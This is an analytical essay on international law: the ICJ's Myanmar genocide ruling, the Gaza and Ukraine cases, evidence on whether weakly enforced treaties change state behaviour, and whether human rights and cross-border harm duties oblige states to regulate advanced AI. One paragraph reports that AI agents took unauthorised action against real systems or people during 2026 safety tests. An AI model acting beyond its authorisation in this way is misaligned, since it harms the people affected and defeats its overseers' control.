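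The majority was surely right that a second motive is no defence, since almost every government that attacks a minority can point to an insurgency. The worry about a looser test is still reasonable, because the Court has jurisdiction only over genocide and such a test would bring in many other atrocities.

The Court's ruling on prevention follows its ruling against Serbia. The prevention ruling concerned attacks by civilians who acted alongside the security forces, and the Court held that a state may not wait passively until a genocide is complete. The duty to investigate begins once there is reasonable suspicion. Investigations must be prompt, thorough and independent, and Myanmar's own commissions and military proceedings did not meet these requirements.

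Myanmar ratified the Convention in 1956, according to the IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Seventy years later, the Court found that Myanmar had still not passed the laws Article V requires. The duty still bound Myanmar even though few governments had ever pressed it to comply.

The remedies go well beyond what Bosnia obtained. Myanmar must pass the missing laws, investigate suspects and prosecute them where the evidence warrants it, and let displaced Rohingya return safely. It must also pay compensation for damage that restitution cannot repair. The Court left the amount for later, and Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation. The Gambia was not injured, but it could claim these remedies on the victims' behalf under the principle in Article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.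 The outcome differs from Bosnia's largely because Myanmar committed the genocide itself, so the Court did not have to decide whether Myanmar's efforts could have stopped someone else.

Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, expects that it will be much harder to turn the order into real redress than to win it. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh. An ethnic armed group, the Arakan Army, now controls most of Rakhine, so Myanmar's government could not return the refugees there safely even if it wanted to.

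Myanmar does not seem to want to comply with the court's judgment. A government spokeswoman called it "unfair" because six judges had dissented, according to Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court’s ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017 and is now president, told his cabinet that the government would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate, but did not say which ones. Head Topics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply* also reports that Britain responded to the ruling by formally recognising the genocide, imposing sanctions on five senior officers and expelling Myanmar's defence attaché. At Britain's request, the Security Council is due to discuss the ruling in private on 7 December 2026, though China and Russia are close to Myanmar's government and could veto any measures.

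### Gaza and Ukraine

South Africa relied on the same common interest when it sued Israel on 29 December 2023 over the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. South Africa accuses Israel of committing genocide and of failing to prevent it. Israel denies this. It says that it is fighting Hamas in self-defence, that it has made "extraordinary efforts" to limit civilian harm and deliver aid, and that Hamas uses civilians as shields.

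The Court has not decided who is right. In January 2024 it found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible and faced an urgent risk, which is enough for emergency orders but is not a finding of genocide. It made further orders in March and May. According to The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case*, they require Israel to ensure that its military does not commit genocidal acts, allow urgently needed aid in without hindrance, and give UN investigators access.

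The two sides also disagree about compliance. allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) reports that rights groups said in 2026 that Israel had not fully complied. South Africa has since made a new submission, which experts cited in Frykberg's *Gaza genocide* (2026) expect to support a later appeal for UN measures. JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa’s ‘blood libel’ genocide case* quotes Israel's deputy attorney general, Gilad Noam, as saying in March that Israel has "always been committed" to its obligations under the Convention. The Court waited until its final judgments against Serbia and Myanmar to rule on whether they had complied with its emergency orders, so an answer on Israel may be years away.

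Israel filed its defence on 12 March 2026 and argued that the Court has no jurisdiction. South Africa has until November 2027 to reply, and Israel then has until May 2029. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the Myanmar judgment means that Israel cannot defeat the claim just by showing that it had a military objective, but South Africa must still prove that an intent to destroy is the only reasonable inference.

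Russia justified its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas region. Ukraine denied this and asked the International Court of Justice to declare the accusation false and the invasion a breach of the Genocide Convention. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia kept fighting.

In February 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Russia's invasion under Article IX, because invading on a false claim of genocide would not in itself breach the Genocide Convention. It kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that Ukraine had not committed genocide in the Donbas. Russia has since made counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide, which Ukraine rejects, and in December 2025 the Court agreed to hear them in the same case. It has not yet ruled on either side's claims.

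### Has being invoked made the duty stronger?

The Convention's duties were as legally binding in 1970 as they are now. No state facing genocide claims in these cases has argued that forty years of disuse had ended the Convention, though each had a strong reason to do so if it were true. Serbia tried to show that it had not been a party when Bosnia sued, and the others have disputed jurisdiction, the facts or the meaning of the text.

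What a government can plausibly say the duty means has changed. In 1994 American officials could advise that the Convention required little of them, because no court had interpreted the word "prevent". After 2007 that advice would be very hard to defend. A perpetrator that has accepted Article IX may also now be sued by a state on another continent, even if its neighbours stay silent. And governments seem to think that a finding of genocide is damaging. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that, before the Myanmar judgment, American officials tried to pressure the Court and its judges over the legal threshold for genocide.

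There is much less evidence that invoking the Convention has protected people while they were in danger. The Srebrenica massacre took place two years after the Court's orders to Serbia. According to Eurasia Review's *Genocide Against The Rohingya*, Myanmar answered the 2020 emergency order with twelve reports saying that it was complying. The Court later found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence as the order required. Invoking the Convention may have prevented some violence, but nobody can now count how much.

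The duty to prevent also remains almost untested against bystanders. Serbia had closer ties to the killers than any other state, and Myanmar's breach took place on its own territory. No international court has yet held that a more distant government did too little to prevent genocide. Nicaragua is seeking roughly that kind of ruling against Germany, which it accuses of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. Germany rejects the accusation and asked the Court in September 2026 to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, as AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports.

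## Do weakly enforced treaties change what states do?

Weakly enforced treaties sometimes change what states do, mostly where states give up little by complying or where people inside a country can use the treaty against their own government. They have a poor record of restraining governments determined to break them. Estimates of their average effect are less reliable than they look, because researchers can rarely tell what a state would have done without the treaty.

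### What a state would have done anyway

Corvia may keep to its 10,000-tonne cod limit only because its fleet cannot catch more. States tend to join treaties that require what they already meant to do, which political scientists call a selection problem. A comparison of members with non-members therefore partly measures what kind of state joins, as well as the treaty's effect.

The problem is common. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the countries that joined the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, but the research reviewed in *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) could not attribute the cuts to the protocol. The research also found little evidence that the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets reduced carbon dioxide emissions among the major industrialised countries.

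Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, if the governments with the worst problems are the ones that join. And a treaty can fail even when its members comply. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) mentions that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

### The review of 224 studies

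*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt so far to measure what treaties achieve. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis. Because the studies measured very different things, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

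Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, and the studies associated it with more child labour. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

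The team also compared ways of holding states to their promises. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. These mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, and that treaties negotiated among a few countries did better than those negotiated among hundreds.

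Poirier and Hoffman go further than the evidence when they conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. A z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. The same effect produces a larger z-statistic in a larger sample, and trade economists often have tens of thousands of observations on pairs of countries, while security researchers have only a few wars and weapons programmes to study. The result on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may have shown no benefit because nobody had studied them rigorously enough.

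Studies found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signature, much smaller ones after ratification, and none after entry into force, when a treaty starts to bind. Of all the findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that legal force matters. Hoffman's team infers that negotiation and social pressure influence states more than the legal duty does. But governments often change their laws before joining a treaty so that they won't be in breach of it. Japan passed an equal employment law in May 1985, a month before it ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women. A study that measured changes only from entry into force would miss that law, although the prospect of being bound had helped to produce it.

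Some researchers have since questioned whether treaties should be judged by a single measure of success. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, compare seven environmental treaties and treat evaluation as a way for the parties to learn and to hold one another accountable. This approach is useful for a treaty whose rules change over time, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that the treaties worked.

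### Do states break treaties on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes give a more hopeful account of why states break treaties. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply, because officials cannot constantly reconsider every policy and so follow the existing rule. Long negotiations also shape a treaty to fit its members' interests, and most officials feel that they ought to obey the law.

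On this view, states rarely defy treaties deliberately. Most breaches have other causes, such as ambiguous text. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, for example, required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border. A government may also be unable to do what it promised. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent has to change how power stations run and how people drive, which requires laws, inspectors and money, and may take even a capable government years. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, technical help, openness and persuasion rather than punishment, which is expensive and difficult to organise.

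The Antarctic Treaty system offers some support for this view. Its members must begin a review of each protected area's management plan at least every five years, though no one can punish them for failing to. Van Elteren finds that, of the plans adopted between 1995 and 2012, members first revised or replaced 54 per cent after five years and another 12 per cent after six. Only 8 of 84 remained unchanged after twelve years. But this is an easy duty for officials who meet regularly anyway, and more demanding decisions have gone less well. Members adopted rules on liability for environmental damage in 2005, but they are still not in force.

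Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply but think this shows very little. They compare states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier music. States likewise avoid treaties they expect to find hard to keep. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done.

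Their argument uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which both sides gain from cooperating but each would gain more in the short run by cheating. Let G be a state's one-time gain from cheating, and B what it gains in each period from mutual compliance compared with having no treaty. If the other side answers cheating by suspending cooperation for n periods, cheating does not pay as long as

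G ≤ B × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

where d, a number below 1, is the value today of a benefit one period later. As a treaty gets deeper, G rises faster than B, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. In their example, each side starts with tariffs of 100 per cent and d is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods' punishment. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on assumptions chosen for illustration, but the general relationship is plausible wherever cheating is tempting.

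Downs and colleagues then look at how deep actual treaties were. The 1972 American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze missile launchers at existing levels, and the 1979 agreement would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, enforcement grew stronger as commitments deepened. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced GATT in 1995, made rulings and retaliation almost automatic.

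From 1954, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks on tankers. The tanks were expensive, but compliance became almost perfect. An inspector could see whether a ship had them, and a port could detain a ship that didn't, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Chayes and Chayes can credit the success to transparency, and Downs and colleagues can credit it to the penalty. The new rule introduced both at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

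Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what compliance rates prove, but they have not shown that deep cooperation always needs penalties. They admit that some deep arms agreements had no enforcement provisions, though the collapse of Soviet power makes these cases hard to interpret. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Some states also fail to comply because of poverty or confusion, and fining a government that has no inspectors will not help it comply.

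### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a good test of weakly enforced duties because other members have little reason to retaliate when a government tortures its own citizens. The torture does them no direct harm, and they cannot sensibly respond in kind. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but breaches were common. After accounting for other differences between countries, Hathaway found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated with worse ones. Hathaway suggested that joining lets a government express support for a principle and earn credit for it, which may reduce the pressure to change.

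Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, gave a more favourable account in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that a treaty works mainly inside the country that ratifies it, by putting an issue on the government's agenda, giving lawyers something to cite in court, and giving activists a promise to hold the government to. She expected treaties to matter most in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, because people in stable democracies already have most of the rights, and judges and activists in stable dictatorships can do little. Her results broadly fitted this prediction. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, report that Simmons linked seven of thirteen agreements to better practices, largely in countries moving towards democracy. Other researchers have found better results where legislatures can block the executive or where the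 civil service is capable.

Chilton and Posner doubt that the treaties caused these improvements. State repression began to ease around the world in the 1970s, before countries joined the 1984 Convention against Torture. States ratify once and almost never leave, so comparing the years before and after ratification largely means comparing earlier years with later ones. Chilton and Posner tested three treaties with five statistical models and found no robust effect. They then assigned ratifications to countries at random and found that these could appear to have effects as large as those of the real ones.

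This is a serious objection to studies that report an average benefit. It weakens Simmons's argument less, because Chilton and Posner used simple models and did not test whether treaties work better in some countries than in others. Courts and activists can enforce a treaty that other governments ignore, but only where they have some freedom to act, and even there the size of the effect is uncertain.

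### The secret Soviet weapons programme

Statistics are little help with weapons treaties, because a single breach may matter more than fifty years of compliance by everyone else. Proposals to limit AI often borrow from these treaties. For instance, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for a system that could halt large AI training runs.

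The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Better evidence came only when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered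 an end to it.

None of the mundane causes that Chayes and Chayes describe can explain this breach, because the ban was clear and any government can refrain from making anthrax bombs. American compliance does little to show that the treaty changed behaviour, because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Convention existed. The Convention did give the American and British governments a legal basis for demanding that Moscow close the programme once they had evidence, but by then the programme had run for well over a decade. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

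### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Dai, a political scientist who studies how treaties gather information, notes that it provides for both routine and special inspections. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

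North Korea suspended its 1993 decision to withdraw a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal again and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, since it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

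Inspection worked in this case, and enforcement largely failed. Other governments knew more than thirteen years before the test that something was wrong, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006. North Korea could also leave the treaty once it decided that a weapon outweighed anything the other parties could offer or threaten. The treaty may still have delayed the bomb, because the inspectors' discovery led to the freeze, which kept the plutonium programme shut for eight years.

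### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were left in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

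Lawyers dispute whether the memorandum is a treaty. Its wording often sounds binding, and Ukraine registered it with the UN in 2014. But the signatories gave "assurances" and avoided the stronger word "guarantees". Belarus had received a similar memorandum, and in 2013 the American embassy there said that document was not legally binding. The dispute makes little difference to whether Russia broke international law, because the UN Charter already forbade the invasion.

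A clearer legal form would probably not have protected Ukraine either. Britain and the United States had not promised to defend it. Ukraine had also sent all its warheads to Russia by June 1996, while Russia's promise had to last indefinitely, so Ukraine had nothing left to withhold when Russia broke it. Simone, in *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest*, argues more generally that powerful states have less to fear from sanctions and damage to their reputation. Russia faced heavy sanctions after 2022, but they came too late to deter the invasion and did not reverse it.

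### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which uses trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Countries have phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it lists, and every UN member has joined.

In 1996, Downs and colleagues cited economists who thought the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and pointed out that most of the early reductions came before ratification. This criticism is fair to the original text, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, but it fits the later rules less well. Members agreed in 1990 to phase these chemicals out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Companies had developed substitutes by then, which made the stricter rules much cheaper to meet, but the prospect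 of regulation had given them a reason to do so.

The Protocol combined help with pressure. Rich countries paid into a fund that covered developing countries' extra costs of complying. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international donors helped pay to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where no inspector had found the illegal production. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

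### What separated success from failure

Other states could detect breaches of the Montreal Protocol and the tanker rules and respond without much harm to themselves. A port, for example, loses little by detaining a foreign ship. Where treaties failed, at least one of these conditions was missing. Nobody could prove the Soviet breach in time, and North Korea's breach was known but dangerous to punish. This may be why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency alone.

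What states had to give up to comply mattered at least as much. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas, whereas North Korea's leaders thought that nuclear weapons kept them in power. No plausible trade penalty would have changed their minds, so the same enforcement clause can work in one treaty and fail in another. Help with the costs also lets more states comply, as it did in Russia's case.

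A ban without inspection or consequences probably will not stop a government that badly wants what the ban forbids. How much an enforcement clause would improve a particular treaty is much less certain. The statistical result may reflect which treaties get such clauses rather than what the clauses do, and the arms control cases are few and famous mainly because they went wrong. Neither kind of evidence would include a weapons programme that a government quietly decided not to start, partly because a treaty forbade it.

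## Does existing international law already oblige states to restrain advanced AI?

Existing international law probably obliges states to assess the serious dangers of advanced AI and take reasonable steps against them. It does not clearly oblige any state to stop developing AI, and no court has clear jurisdiction to make the United States or China do so. No treaty written for AI is in force, so any duty has to come from older, more general rules. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* points out that most international rules apply to new technologies as well as old ones, as the ICJ held in 1996 for the rules on weapons. But courts developed the relevant duties in cases about mudslides, rubbish tips and factory fumes, and lawyers disagree about how far they extend to a catastrophe that may never happen.

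### The right-to-life argument

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They start from the right to life, which is protected by Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ("the Covenant") and by the main regional human rights treaties. In their view the right is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined those treaties.

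The right to life forbids a state's own agents to kill people arbitrarily. This applies to a government that builds or uses a lethal AI system, but not to private companies, because human rights treaties bind only states. States must also protect people from threats they did not create, including non-human ones. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for deaths in a mudslide because officials had ignored warnings and neglected the town's defences. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must guard against dangerous AI whether a company controls the system or has lost control of it.

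Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause extinction and, if so, how likely it is. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle began in environmental law and spread to chemicals, food safety and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues argue that it is now a general principle of international law.

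The last step in the argument is to interpret the right to life as requiring precaution. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, says that states must act against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Both the Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have endorsed precaution against environmental threats. The European Court requires states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a reservoir near people's homes, before anything goes wrong. On this argument, the same duty requires states to take precautions against human extinction from AI.

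Under the European case law, regulation must cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the dangerous activity, and the state must keep assessing the risk. But governments have some freedom to choose their methods, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what AI regulation should look like. Even if their argument is entirely right, a government could choose licences and safety tests over a ban.

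Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, similarly says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that human rights law requires states to reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear.

### Is precaution really a duty?

The duty to protect life is well established, but using precaution to extend it is much more doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether it requires governments to act or only justifies action they choose to take. If it only justifies action, it could help a state that restricts AI products defend itself against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige any state to restrict them. Druzin and colleagues cite most of these opposing authorities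 and still favour the stronger reading.

Another critic, the American law professor John McGinnis, argues that regulating AI now would sacrifice certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. This is a good reply about policy, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal duty. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has urged states to use AI to improve health and protect life, so a government could also invoke the right to life against restraint, arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths too.

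Druzin and colleagues rely on one case that supports their argument less than they suggest. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee considered a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders that Australia had done too little about rising seas, which threatened their islands within 10 to 15 years. The Committee was willing to look that far ahead, but it rejected the claim under the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The islanders won on their rights to family life and to their own culture. A complaint about an AI catastrophe several years away could fail for the same reason as the right-to-life claim.

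### Testing the argument on the United States

The United States is the obvious test case, because it ratified the Covenant in 1992 and most of the leading AI companies are American. In 2023 a White House research strategy listed among long-term risks "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". Companies say they are trying to build such systems, and the government clearly has the power to license them. On this argument, the United States knows of a threat to life, could reduce it and has failed to do so.

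The evidence of danger has grown since then. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Developers' staff have also warned of the danger. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

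No government could now plausibly claim that it had not been warned. The July incidents make serious cyberattacks by AI agents foreseeable, but they are weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. The European Court's case law on distant dangers is mixed. The court held Turkey responsible for a 1993 methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, which experts had warned about two years earlier. But in 1997 it rejected a claim by people who lived near a Swiss nuclear power station, because they had not shown that they faced a specific and imminent danger. The Swiss case was about the right to a court hearing, but it shows how a judge might treat a claim about AI.

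The right-to-life argument is therefore strongest for disasters short of extinction. But many of the precautions a government could take against such disasters would also reduce the risk of extinction, such as making developers test their models, secure them against theft and keep a working means of shutting them down.

Foreigners would face a further problem because Article 2 of the Covenant requires a state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Human Rights Committee thinks that a state must also regulate companies whose activities directly and foreseeably threaten lives abroad, but the United States rejects this. Druzin and colleagues treat the wider reading as clear, mainly because of a 2017 opinion by the Inter-American Court. They overstate the agreement among courts. In 2024 the European Court refused to let young people in Portugal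 sue about thirty other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions.

The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because the victims would include everyone in the United States. The government has a duty to protect those people on any reading of Article 2, and protecting them would require the same regulation of the same companies.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument. The United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. It does accept complaints from other states that have made the same declaration, but governments have almost never used that procedure, and it ends in conciliation. The Covenant has no clause that lets states take disputes over it to an international court, and the Committee's findings do not bind states as a judgment would. The United States also ratified on the understanding that people could not rely on the Covenant's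 main articles directly in American courts. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is bound only by a signatory's limited duty and by customary law.

The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. In 2024 it held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to regulate greenhouse gas emissions adequately. A similar claim about AI is conceivable, but the Swiss case rested on a scientific consensus about climate change, and there is not yet a comparable consensus about the risks of AI.

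### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A state's duty to prevent serious harm to other states comes from customary law, so it binds both the United States and China. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State. The ICJ applied a broader version of the duty in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

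In July 2025, the Court explained the environmental version of this duty in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by the General Assembly. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one carries unusual authority. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. According to the official text, published in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the duty applies when there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. Whether such a risk exists depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

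The Court judges a state's efforts by due diligence, as it did with Serbia's duty to prevent genocide. Due diligence is a standard for judging whether a state has performed some other duty, and Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) stresses that the Court did not recognise it as a duty of its own. To show that a government's lack of "due diligence over AI" breaches international law, a critic therefore has to identify the duty that the government performed carelessly, such as protecting life or preventing harm abroad.

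The standard is demanding. A state must adopt laws and procedures and enforce them vigilantly. It must actively look for scientific information, and the standard can become stricter as knowledge improves. It must also assess the risks of an activity and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. States with greater capabilities must do more.

The opinion partly supports the argument of Druzin and colleagues, who published a few months earlier. The Court held that precaution guides states in deciding how much diligence they owe, so uncertainty does not excuse inaction. But it treated precaution as a guide to applying other duties, not as a separate duty to regulate every uncertain threat.

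The Court's reasoning about private companies is probably the most useful for AI. A state can be responsible if it fails to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. Columbia Law School explains that the breach is the state's own failure to regulate, so nobody has to prove that the companies acted for the state. By the same reasoning, a government could not escape responsibility for a dangerous AI model just because a private laboratory had built it.

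States must also try in good faith to agree on collective action against climate change. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe these duties *erga omnes*, meaning to the international community as a whole and not only to the other parties to a treaty.

### How far the climate opinion carries over to AI

The opinion applies directly to AI only where AI damages the environment, for example through emissions from data centres. For other harms, a lawyer would have to argue by analogy or rely on the broader rule of 1949. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities offer some support. They cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and many experts see advanced AI as such an activity. But they apply only to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They would probably cover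 the escape of an engineered virus from an AI-run laboratory, but they would not cover an election swung by AI propaganda. The articles have also never become a treaty.

Governments have resisted a similar extension before. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks, but called this a voluntary norm. Britain and Israel have since doubted that customary law contains any such duty specific to cyberspace. An attack by an escaped AI agent would raise almost the same issue.

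A court would also find it harder to say what diligence requires for AI than for climate change. On climate, a judge can consult decades of treaties and the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose main findings governments approve line by line. AI has no comparable body of agreed science or rules. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

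This lack of practice weakens the claim that a specific customary duty to regulate AI developers already exists. It is weaker evidence about the United States and China, which the study left out. A government with no frontier developer on its territory cannot license one, so its inaction is little evidence of what a host state is obliged to do. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that imposes duties concerning catastrophic risk on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most likely, the general duty to prevent harm already covers AI, but states have agreed on very little of what it requires.

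Some of that content may come from practice between the two leading powers. On 24 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies, which Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, calls the one noteworthy result of their summit. Diligence in environmental law includes warning another state of an emergency. But both governments may have agreed to the hotline without believing that the law required it, and one agreement is far from a general custom.

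Under international environmental law, a state can be in breach before any harm occurs. A duty of prevention would be of little use otherwise. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. If the same rule applied to AI, a state could be in breach for letting a company train or deploy a dangerous model without any assessment, even if nothing went wrong.

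### Could the Genocide Convention apply?

The Genocide Convention's duty to prevent could require states to act when people deliberately use AI to destroy a protected group. The ICJ held in Bosnia's case against Serbia that the duty begins once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Suppose a Corvian company runs an AI service that a foreign militia uses to track members of an ethnic minority, and Corvia learns that the militia intends to wipe that minority out. Corvia can cut off the service, so it must. The duty applies even if the company doesn't wish to harm anyone, because the militia's intent makes the killing genocide.

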